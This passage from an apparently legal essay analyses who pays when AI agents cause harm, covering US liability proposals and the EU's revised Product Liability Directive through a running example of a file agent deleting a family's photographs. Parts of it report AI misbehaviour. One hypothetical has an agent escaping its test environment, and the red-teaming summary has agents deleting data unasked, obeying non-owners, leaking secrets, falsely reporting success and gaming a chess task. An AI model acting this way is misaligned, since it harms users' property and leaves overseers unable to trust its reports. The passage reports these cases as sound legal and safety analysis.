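At the same Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something similar in her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The act is still a discussion draft, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc says it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

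Suppose a developer tests its agent in the best isolated environment anyone knows how to build, with a specification that forbids the agent from leaving, and the agent escapes and damages another company's database. The developer would probably owe nothing under the Hawley–Murphy bill, but would have to pay under Trahan's draft. Even reasonable care is not enough to avoid liability under that draft, so following the specification would not excuse the developer.

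The draft may not help the family, because the family is a customer. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Distinguishing third parties from customers makes sense if the reason for strict liability is that the victim never agreed to the risk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The proposal, as reported, specifies which companies would be liable for such attacks but not what a victim would have to prove. It could therefore be as lenient as the Hawley–Murphy bill or as strict as Trahan's, and it could include a conformance excuse. It would not cover the photo case unless the file agent ran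 on a model that could also carry out cyberattacks and the framework covered all the harm such models do.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying that when one explodes in someone's house, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer pays.

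These two speakers wanted different rules. The withdrawn directive would have helped victims prove fault-based claims under national law, by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Anyone at fault, whether a developer or a deployer, would have paid for any harm that national law already compensated, but no one would have been liable without fault. In the photo case, the family would still have had to show that the two-year rule was careless. A developer would have been liable only if it had been careless, whether or not its agent followed the specification.

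Van Sparrentak's charger example is closer to strict liability for defective products, which the EU already has and has extended to software. Her demand that a liability act also cover testing and development would be new. Product liability normally begins when a product reaches the market, so it does little for a company whose systems an agent attacks during a test.

The centre-right opposed new rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. But in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

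The AI Act does little to settle who compensates the victim. It lets the Commission demand information from AI companies and fine them, but the fines go to public funds. A family that has lost its photographs, or a business with a damaged database, has to seek compensation another way.

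## How the revised EU directive treats software and later updates

In Europe, the family would probably sue under product liability law. The European Union's revised directive also contains the most detailed answer so far to when a developer's responsibility for an agent ends, a question on which the four rules differ.

Under the 1985 directive, a producer was liable mainly for defects the product had when it went into circulation. That suited products like washing machines, which the manufacturer can't alter after selling them. But a developer can change a file agent on a million computers overnight, and can also learn of a danger and fail to fix it.

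The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products that reached the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 fixed this, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Software as a product

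Article 4(1) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of the directive, add that this includes AI systems. Software counts whether it sits on the customer's computer or runs in the cloud as a subscription. Recitals aren't binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

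The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on an agent somebody else built also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most of the best-known AI developers are, the victim can also claim from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

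Information, however, is not a product under the directive. Recital 13 lists media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. When the file agent deletes the archive, running software does the damage, so the exclusion doesn't apply. If the agent wrongly told the family that a folder contained only temporary files, and they deleted it themselves, the developer could argue that bad information caused the loss. The family would reply that the software produced the information, and the directive doesn't clearly settle who is right.

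### When the manufacturer is in control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer can be in control of a product in two ways. The first is to supply or modify some part of the product, including by an update, or to consent to someone else doing so. The second is simply to be able to supply updates, directly or through another company.

The second way applies to almost every commercial agent. A developer that runs the file agent on its own servers can change it at any time, and so can one whose program checks for updates whenever it starts. It doesn't matter whether the developer uses this ability. Reed Smith advises companies to document how long they will support a product and when they decide to stop. That is sensible, but announcing the end of support probably doesn't end the developer's control if it can still send updates.

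A developer's responsibility for another company's software depends partly on whether the developer consented to its use. If the file agent can use another firm's photo-sorting tool and the developer presents that tool as part of the agent, the developer is responsible for the tool's defects, including any the other firm introduces later. But according to recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding a connection. Publishing an open interface therefore doesn't by itself make a developer responsible for every tool that can connect to it.

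Recital 51 states explicitly that control over a product doesn't create a duty to update it, but a developer that leaves a danger in place may be liable for the resulting harm. German lawyers call such a requirement an *Obliegenheit*. Nobody can enforce it, but whoever neglects it loses a legal advantage. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill that brings the directive into German law, states in its explanatory notes that a manufacturer that can still influence its product has an *Obliegenheit* to adapt it to new safety requirements.

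### What counts as a defect, and at what moment

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may expect or the law requires. The article doesn't mention the developer's specification. A court considers what the public at large may expect, so it can find the file agent defective whether the agent follows the two-year rule or breaks a rule about asking first.

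Disclosure helps the developer less than it would in some American states. A product's presentation and instructions are relevant, but under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The recital also counts some careless use as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. By analogy, a developer should expect some people to click "yes" without reading.

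Three of the circumstances that a court must consider are especially important for agents.

Article 7(2)(c) concerns a product's ability to go on learning after its release. Suppose the file agent initially asks before each deletion. After the family has approved forty deletions in a row, it infers that they don't want to be asked and deletes the archive. The developer can't defend the agent by describing only how it behaved on the day of sale. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

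Under Article 7(2)(e), courts normally judge a product as of the moment it reaches the market or, if the manufacturer keeps control of it, the moment that control ends. Under the Bundestag's bill, if control has not ended when the accident happens, as is common, the court looks at the moment of the harm. If people can reasonably expect more of agents in 2029 than in 2027, an agent launched in 2027 that causes harm in 2029 while the developer still controls it has to meet the 2029 expectations.

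Article 7(2)(f) makes safety law relevant, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. These duties don't help the family, because the two-year rule isn't a security flaw. They could help someone whose files disappear because a criminal hijacked the agent, since the reports would show when the developer learned of the flaw. Article 13(1) would also prevent the developer from reducing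 its liability by blaming the criminal.

Even as expectations rise, a product isn't defective under Article 7(3) for the sole reason that a better version exists or comes out later. If the agent deletes the archive in March and the developer adds a confirmation step in July, the family can't win on the July update alone. Otherwise, developers would hesitate to improve their products, because each improvement would count as an admission that the earlier version was defective. But the words "sole reason" still allow the update to be used alongside other evidence, for example to show that a confirmation step was technically easy.

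### Evidence and presumptions

The family still bears the burden of proof, but Articles 9 and 10 lighten it in stages. Once the family has presented enough to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends the hearing. Under recital 42, the developer may have to compile what it has into a new document, such as a readable timeline from millions of lines of raw logs.

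The court then presumes that the agent was defective if any of these is true:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The family shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The example in the recitals is an exploding glass bottle.

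If the family establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link. In complicated cases, where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to rely on this rule. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

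If the developer has a log of what the agent did and withholds it, the first presumption applies. If the agent never kept a log, the developer has nothing to disclose, so the court presumes a defect only if the law required logging. If it didn't, the family can still try the fallback.

An agent's conformance to its specification matters at some of these points and not at others.

| Issue | Does it matter whether the agent followed its specification? |
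|---|---|
| Defect, Article 7(1) | Only as evidence. A published promise to ask first may raise what people can expect. |
| Breach of safety requirements, Article 10(2)(b) | No. The requirements that count are the law's, not the developer's. |
| Obvious malfunction, Article 10(2)(c) | Yes. An agent that skips its own required question looks like a malfunction, while one that applies the two-year rule is working as designed. |
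| Defences based on legal requirements or another manufacturer's design, Article 11(1)(d) and (f) | Only if someone other than the developer imposed the harmful feature. |
| Later-defect and development-risk defences, Article 11(1)(c) and (e) | No. |

The third row is most likely to affect the family. In the variant, where the agent broke its rule, they have a good chance of getting a court to presume the agent was defective. In the original case, they probably have to argue that it fell short of what people are entitled to expect of a file agent. That shouldn't be hard when the agent has erased the only copy of their photographs, but the developer can respond.

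### Two defences that are easy to confuse

Two of the defences in Article 11 involve time.

The later-defect defence, in Article 11(1)(c), applies when a product was probably fine when it reached the market and became defective afterwards. The development-risk defence, now in Article 11(1)(e), applies when no one could have discovered the defect, even if it was present from the first day.

Article 11(2) removes the first of these defences for most agents. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect is due to any of the following, as long as the cause is within its control:

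- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of the updates needed to maintain safety
- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions
- a substantial modification of the product.

Suppose the file agent launched with a confirmation prompt before every deletion, and an update in April replaced the prompt with the two-year rule. The agent deletes the archive in May. The developer can prove that the defect didn't exist at launch, but this no longer helps, because its own update introduced the defect.

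Article 11(2) expressly departs from point (c) but doesn't mention point (e), so the development-risk defence remains available for software. The developer whose agent moved the photographs to a faulty memory chip can therefore still use it, even though the developer controls and updates the agent. If Article 11(2) had removed this defence too, developers of updatable software in the EU would already face liability for undiscoverable defects.

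### Whether ignorance at launch is enough

Another change to the development-risk defence concerns timing. The 1985 version referred to the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new version refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

Some summaries leave out the second half. Reed Smith describes the defence in terms of knowledge at the time of release, and so does the survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues at Covington & Burling, 2025, updated August 2026). A developer that relied on these descriptions might record the state of scientific knowledge on launch day and then stop following later research.

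The revised directive excuses a developer who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at launch "or" while the product was under the developer's control. The scope of this defence depends on how that "or" is read. On the reading that favours developers, they only have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable at one of those times.

The wording gives developers a decent argument. Article 7(2)(e) clearly makes launch the relevant moment unless the manufacturer keeps control, in which case it is the moment when control ends. Article 11(1)(e) could have repeated that formula but does not.

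On the stricter reading, a developer that keeps control has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time during that control, at least up to the accident. Recital 52 supports this reading because it describes the defence using only the period of control and doesn't mention launch. Recital 59 is less help because it repeats the ambiguous "or".

The developer-friendly reading also makes the new words nearly redundant. Scientific knowledge rarely shrinks, so a developer that can prove a defect was undiscoverable throughout two years of control can nearly always prove that it was undiscoverable on the first day. The extra option would still have some use for defects introduced by a later update, since it is odd to ask whether anyone could have discovered a defect before it existed.

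The Bundestag's bill is stricter because it applies the knowledge test at the same moment as the defect test, so the knowledge available at launch isn't decisive for a product still under the manufacturer's control. According to the explanatory notes, manufacturers must therefore keep following science and technology while they have control, and fix defects that become discoverable.

The stricter reading is probably right, because it fits the recital and the reason for including control, which is that someone who can still prevent the harm should stay alert. But it can be harsh. If a laboratory publishes the danger on Monday and the agent deletes the archive on Tuesday, the defect was discoverable by the time of the accident, though no developer could have written, tested and released an update overnight. The directive has no grace period, but a court could soften this by holding that a day-old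 paper isn't yet accessible knowledge.

Only the European Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU. If it chose the lenient reading, Germany's rule would be too strict, because Article 3 generally forbids member states to go beyond the directive.

### An agent launched in January 2027

Suppose a developer launches the file agent in January 2027 with a specification that requires it to ask before deleting photographs. But a hidden weakness makes the agent skip the question when a folder's name contains certain ordinary words. Suppose also, to be generous to the developer, that nobody could have discovered this kind of failure in January.

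In June, a university laboratory publishes a free paper in English that describes the failure and how to test for it. The developer can update every copy of its agent but doesn't. In September, the agent deletes the family's archive without asking.

The directive applies because the agent reached the market after 8 December 2026. The agent is defective because the public can expect a file agent not to destroy irreplaceable photographs without asking. The relevant moment for judging this is September, when the developer still controls the agent.

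The later-defect defence fails on the facts, because the weakness was there from the start. The developer might try to argue that the agent only became defective in June, when the paper changed what people could expect. Article 11(2) blocks that argument, both because the agent is software and because the developer failed to supply an update needed for safety. (Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article itself refers to safety in general.)

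The developer's remaining defence is development risk, which succeeds if ignorance at launch is enough. But if knowledge available during the period of control also counts, the defence fails, because the paper had been available for three months before the accident, whether or not the developer's staff read it.

If the agent had deleted the archive in March, the developer would have been excused on either reading. If the developer had offered an update in July and the family had negligently failed to install it, the court could have reduced or refused compensation under Article 13(2). Installing the update automatically would have avoided a dispute over whether the family was negligent.

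### The American duty to warn after a sale

American law would treat the same events differently. The *Restatement (Third)* covers only foreseeable risks, so a failure that nobody could have discovered in January would not make the agent's design defective. The family would have to rely on a separate duty to warn customers of dangers discovered later.

*Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) is an early example. General Motors learned soon after selling some Buicks that their power brakes could fail. It told its dealers but not the owners, and a car whose brakes had failed then injured a man working in a garage. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned the owners.

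Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a seller liable if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning after the sale. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

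The second and third conditions are easy to meet, because a developer with a million registered users can email them all in an afternoon. The first is harder, because the family would have to show that a reasonable developer would have known about the June paper. That standard demands less of the developer than the European test of the most advanced accessible knowledge. It is also debatable whether one lost archive per thousand users is serious enough, and not every state recognises the duty.

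The bigger difference is that an American developer has probably done enough by emailing a clear warning in June, even if it never repairs the agent. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall or the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. In Europe, the email wouldn't make a defective agent safe. It would help the developer mainly if the family ignored it, because the court could then reduce their compensation.

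### Openly released weights

Suppose instead that the developer publishes its model's weights, the internal values that training produced, for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. The dates are the same.

The directive might not apply, because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion almost certainly covers a university group that posts its model weights for other researchers. It does not cover a company that charges for its weights, or one that collects personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The position is less clear for a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid cloud service, a case the recitals don't mention. Software may also not count as free and open-source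 under recital 14 if its licence restricts who may use it or for what purpose, as some open-weight licences do.

If the release was commercial, the next question is whether the developer still controls the model. It can't change copies that people have already downloaded, but it could post a corrected version on the same web page. Article 4(5)(b) refers only to "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". On a broad reading, any developer still in business has that ability, so control over openly released weights would almost never end. On a narrower reading, the developer must be able to get the update to copies already in use. The narrower reading better fits the word "retains" in recital 19, though a developer whose users routinely download its new versions would be a borderline case.

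If the developer can't update anything, its control ended in January, so a court judges both the defect and the state of knowledge as of January. The developer is excused because the June paper came too late to count against it.

| | If ignorance at launch is enough | If knowledge during control counts |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable agent, harm in March | Excused | Excused |
| Updatable agent, harm in September | Excused | Pays |
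| Weights that the developer can't update, harm in September | Excused | Excused |

Article 11(2) removes the later-defect defence only for causes within the manufacturer's control. If an unrelated third party retrains the weights and causes the agent to mishandle photographs, the original developer can still use the defence by proving that the defect arose after release.

The family may still be able to get compensation. If they bought a finished file agent from a software firm that had built it on the open weights, that firm is the agent's manufacturer. It can update its own product, for example by adding a few lines of ordinary code that require a confirmation, so the June paper counts against it on the stricter reading. Recital 15 confirms that a manufacturer is liable for defects in free software that it builds into a commercial product, even when the software's developers are not. But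 the family may have nobody to sue if they downloaded the weights and ran them at home.

### Updates that make a new product

If the software firm also retrains the weights heavily enough to count as a substantial modification, and then sells the result, Article 8(2) makes it the manufacturer of the modified model too.

Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. According to recital 40, an update can meet this test, and so can an AI system's continued learning.

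A firm that modifies someone else's product has a defence if the damage came from a part it didn't change. This defence is easy to apply to a rebuilt bicycle, but it is much less clear what counts as an unchanged part of a neural network after retraining has slightly adjusted all its internal values.

Substantial modification also affects how long the developer can be liable. A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Separately, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The ten-year period restarts when the product is substantially modified, but not after an ordinary update.

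For the agent launched in January 2027, claims therefore expire in January 2037. If in January 2030 the developer gives it the power to make bank payments, and nobody foresaw that in the initial risk assessment, a new period runs until January 2040. If the developer only releases small corrections, its liability ends in 2037, even if it still controls the agent, charges for it and updates it every week. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility should last as long as control.

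The test gives developers a reason to write broad risk assessments. A developer that lists payments, email and web browsing as possible future features in a 2027 assessment can argue, if it later adds one of them, that it foresaw the change. That argument is weaker if the assessment named the feature without considering its dangers.

The same test will matter for agents already on sale before the new rules began. If the developer launched the file agent in November 2026, the 1985 directive still governs it, and that directive didn't mention software. Small updates don't change this. But recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a developer that replaces its old agent's model with a far more capable one may bring the agent under the new directive.

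### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim under the directive. If an AI agent wipes a company's database, the company has to rely on contract law, negligence or some other national rule. The directive therefore doesn't help most of the companies that AI agents have broken into.

People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property is excluded only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but data is excluded if the owner makes any professional use of it. Suppose a wedding photographer keeps family and client pictures on one laptop. If an agent overheats and ruins the laptop, the photographer can claim for it. If the agent deletes family pictures that the photographer also uses to advertise the business, the photographer can't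 claim for them. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property or data. This is a large gap for agents that shop, book and invest. The man whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship would get nothing. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive wouldn't change that. The directive doesn't cover leaked data either, which falls under data protection law.

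The family's photographs qualify as private data. Recital 20 gives the example of "digital files deleted from a hard drive". Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate.

How much the family gets depends on national law. Under the Bundestag's bill, they could claim what a specialist would charge to restore the files, even if they never hired one. If nobody can restore the files, the family could claim only the data's economic value, which may be almost nothing for wedding pictures. The bill's notes mention compensation for non-material loss in connection with injuries to body and health, but not with lost data. A German family could therefore win on every point about defects, control and updates and still receive very little.

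### What the member states have done

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced in October that the Bundestag had passed its act. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) told German consumers that from 9 December they could claim for data lost through faulty apps and AI systems. Austria is late. Januschewsky, who builds software there, reported on 4 December that consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

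National laws mostly have to match the directive, but Article 18 lets countries depart from the development-risk defence in two ways. A country that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country can also introduce a new exception if it covers only specific categories of products, serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. The country has to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

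Finland has long disallowed the defence and plans to keep doing so, so a Finnish family could recover damages even for the faulty memory chip. Hungary limits the defence for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany excludes certain genetically modified products from it. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Neither law firm's survey lists a country that has removed it for AI. Article 18 seems to allow a government to remove it for, say, agents that can delete files or make payments, if it could justify doing so. It would be harder to justify treating all software as a "specific" category.

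Countries also differ on evidence, where the directive gives them less freedom. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents by organising information it already has. Finland's draft limits orders to how existing evidence is presented, which fits poorly with recital 42. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may obtain a presumption more easily. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

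A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a family in Austria whose photographs an agent deleted can't sue the developer under the directive itself. Until Austria passes a law implementing the directive, a judge has to apply the existing statute and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording permits. If the wording doesn't allow the family's claim against the developer, they may instead have a claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

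## Whether unpredictable behaviour is a defect that could have been discovered

The agent in the earlier example, launched in January 2027, should have asked before deleting photographs but didn't when a folder's name contained certain ordinary words. The example rests on the assumption that nobody could have discovered this at launch. A real developer would have to prove that, and the family's lawyer would reply that everybody knows trained agents sometimes do things nobody intended.

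The two sides define the defect differently. An agent's general tendency to fail in unforeseen ways is well known, so the development-risk defence fails if that tendency is the defect. The defence may succeed if the defect is the particular failure that destroyed the archive, since perhaps nobody could have found it. The directive excuses defects that nobody could discover, but has no rule for how specifically a court should describe them.

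### One deletion, five descriptions

The same deletion fits all of these descriptions.

| Description of the defect | Could anyone have discovered it by January 2027? | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents sometimes behave in ways nobody intended | Yes | Fails |
| File agents sometimes skip a question they should ask | Yes | Fails |
| This agent skips the question in some folders but not others | Probably, with enough tests on varied folders | Probably fails |
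| This agent skips the question when three particular words appear in the folder's name | Perhaps not | May succeed |
| This agent will delete this family's archive in September | No | Succeeds |

The last description is useless because it would excuse every accident. The first has the opposite problem because it would abolish the defence for anything an AI system learns. Germany's airbag judgment points towards the second, because the court considered the general risk of the chosen design, not the particular potholes.

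The defence is meant to excuse a producer that had no way to prepare, so a court could sensibly choose the most general description of the defect from which a competent developer would have known what to do. "Agents sometimes behave oddly" is too vague. "File agents sometimes skip a required question" is specific enough, because even without knowing which words cause the problem, the developer can add a few lines of ordinary code that block every deletion until the user has clicked "yes". On this approach, the defence fails in the example.

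### The case for refusing the defence

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), an independent group set up by the European Commission, made an early official proposal to deny AI developers this defence. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommended strict liability for producers of defective digital technologies and added that "a development risk defence should not apply".

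The group's explanation is narrower than its recommendation. In the explanation, the group would refuse the defence where "it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur". That condition covers an agent whose behaviour comes from training, but not necessarily one that loses files because of an unknown physical effect in a memory chip. The group reasoned that the manufacturer of an evolving product creates only a general framework for its behaviour and leaves the details open, so sharing benefits and risks fairly means that the manufacturer bears the losses too.

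According to Izquierdo Grau, those who take a similar view include the law professors Piotr Machnikowski and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, who argue that products that learn are inherently unpredictable, so the company selling them should carry that risk. There is also a practical argument for abolishing the defence altogether. Courts hardly ever accept it, but companies can still plead it, which lengthens lawsuits and may deter victims with good claims.

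The argument from inherent unpredictability seems too broad. Every drug company knows that a new drug may have side effects nobody has thought of. If that knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, courts would have to refuse it for medicines too, even in a disaster like thalidomide, which inspired the defence. Izquierdo Grau wants to keep the defence for medicines and food but finds it extremely hard to apply to AI, so that position depends on a relevant difference between those products and AI.

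Unlike a drug company facing an unknown side effect, a developer can often block a harm without knowing its cause. If ordinary code keeps every deleted file for 30 days, the photographs survive no matter why the agent skipped the question. A general warning is therefore much more useful to the developer of a file agent than to a drug company, and it is fairer to hold the warning against the developer. This reasoning is weaker for a self-driving car, which has to act at once and can't undo a collision.

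For agents that keep learning after the sale, a simpler argument may lead to the same result. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), to which Machnikowski and Borghetti both contributed, observes that a hazardous ability to learn could itself be the defect. A developer who built that ability in on purpose could hardly call it undiscoverable. But the institute uses the point only against the later-defect defence. The point also doesn't help when an agent's internal values stay fixed after release and the bad behaviour came from training, as in the folder-name example.

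### Whether training data make an agent predictable

Izquierdo Grau argues, more surprisingly, that AI isn't very unpredictable. A self-driving car bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and from the rest of its fleet. In a new and critical situation, it will do whatever is most reasonable given that data, so its manufacturer can largely predict what it will do. The product's normal use and the information it gets from other products narrow the possibilities further. Izquierdo Grau thinks this is true of any product with AI.

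This is only partly right, because a developer can have the data without knowing what the system learned from it. More data does make common situations more predictable, and an agent that has handled a million folders of office documents will probably handle the next one correctly. But in the variant of the photo case, the developer could have read every training example, all of them about office documents, and still not known whether the agent would ask about photographs. Data is also scarcest in the new and critical situations where a wrong decision may do the most damage. Connections to other products can add to the problem, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies lists them among the reasons why a product's performance is hard to predict.

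Rejecting this argument doesn't help developers much, because Izquierdo Grau also argues that any remaining unpredictability is a risk implicit in every product with AI, and so isn't an unknown risk. On that reasoning, the developer either should have predicted the agent's behaviour or knew that it was selling something unpredictable.

### The case for allowing it

In a 2020 article on self-driving cars that Izquierdo Grau quotes, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas predicted that the defence would play "a key role" despite its very strict requirements, especially when a learning algorithm proves inadequate and causes an avoidable accident. They wanted courts to weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the danger, the product's benefits and the cost of a safer design, and to tolerate only minimal risks of personal injury.

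Izquierdo Grau objects that this does not clearly separate the defence from the question of whether the algorithm is defective. The criticism is fair, because costs and benefits may help a court decide whether a car is defective, but the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A car maker that knew about a flaw can't use the defence, even if it considered the flaw too expensive to fix.

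Still, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas have a point about cars. A car will meet combinations of weather, road layout and other people's driving that no test has included. If it misreads one of them, the problem may have been impossible to find beforehand. There may also be no simple safeguard, because a car that stops suddenly whenever it is unsure can cause a crash.

The EU's legislators also gave the defenders some support. Izquierdo Grau reports that most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed deleting the defence. The adopted directive keeps it, without an exception for AI. A court that treated all learned behaviour as a known risk would come close to creating the exception that the legislators left out, although software developers could still use the defence for something like the faulty memory chip.

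### Whether a known risk lowers what people may expect

If everyone knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, a developer can also argue that the public isn't entitled to expect anything safer. If that argument succeeds, the agent isn't defective and the developer doesn't need an excuse.

The European Law Institute notes that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, whereas defects in traditional products are exceptions. The law doesn't require absolute safety, and nobody can reasonably expect an agent never to put a file in the wrong folder. The institute leaves national courts to decide how much safety people may expect, and thinks rapid technical progress will make this particularly difficult.

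But the test is what people have a right to expect, and knowing about a danger can raise that standard. People expect seat belts partly because they know that cars crash. Similarly, someone who knows that agents make mistakes can expect a way to undo them. The Commission's draft of the directive mentioned life-sustaining medical devices as products that create particularly high expectations because they are so risky. Izquierdo Grau would apply similarly high expectations to AI systems. A file agent is less dangerous than a life-sustaining device, but permanent deletion is among the most dangerous things it does, so people may expect the most care there.

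The developer will also have trouble combining this argument with the development-risk defence. It would be saying that the agent wasn't defective because everyone knew about the danger, and that the defect is excusable because nobody could have known about it. Both can be true only if the first claim is about agents' mistakes in general and the second is about the folder names in particular.

A court could reasonably require the developer to describe the danger the same way throughout its argument. If the danger is that agents skip required questions, the defence fails because the developer knew about it, as the public did. The developer may have a defence if the danger is the three words in the folder's name, but it can't then claim that the public had come to accept that danger, because nobody had heard of it.

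### What researchers have already published

How much a developer could have discovered depends partly on what others had published by then. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six agents and trying to break them. The agents had memory, email accounts, file storage and unrestricted access to the command line, which lets an agent control a computer by typing instructions. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

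In the resulting case studies, agents took destructive actions on their own systems, obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave away sensitive information. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

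This is weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to cause failures and gave the agents more freedom than a careful developer would. But frequency hardly matters for the development-risk defence. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They wrote in English and put the full chat logs online, so a developer could hardly call their findings inaccessible.

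At least three types of failure were public knowledge well before January 2027.

| Type of failure | Published evidence | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible deletion without asking | OpenAI's behaviour document warned about it in October 2025, and Shapira and colleagues observed destructive actions in February 2026 | Run the agent on a disposable copy of a computer and compare the files before and after |
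| False reports of success | Shapira and colleagues, February 2026 | Compare the agent's report with what is on the disk |
| Specification gaming | Palisade's chess experiment, which Ward described in 2026 | Palisade's own test used chess, so a file agent would need a task of its own with a tempting shortcut |

A developer's own publications can also be evidence against it. Many AI companies publish a system card for each new model, reporting the tests they ran and the misbehaviour they found. If a developer reported in a card that its model skipped confirmations, it can't plausibly argue that nobody could have discovered this behaviour.

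A developer that found the defect before launch can't keep the defence by hiding its results, because it has already proved that the defect could be found. A rival's secret results don't defeat the defence on their own, because the law counts only accessible knowledge. But if the rival used published methods, its success suggests that anyone else could have found the same problem.

### Knowing, detecting and preventing

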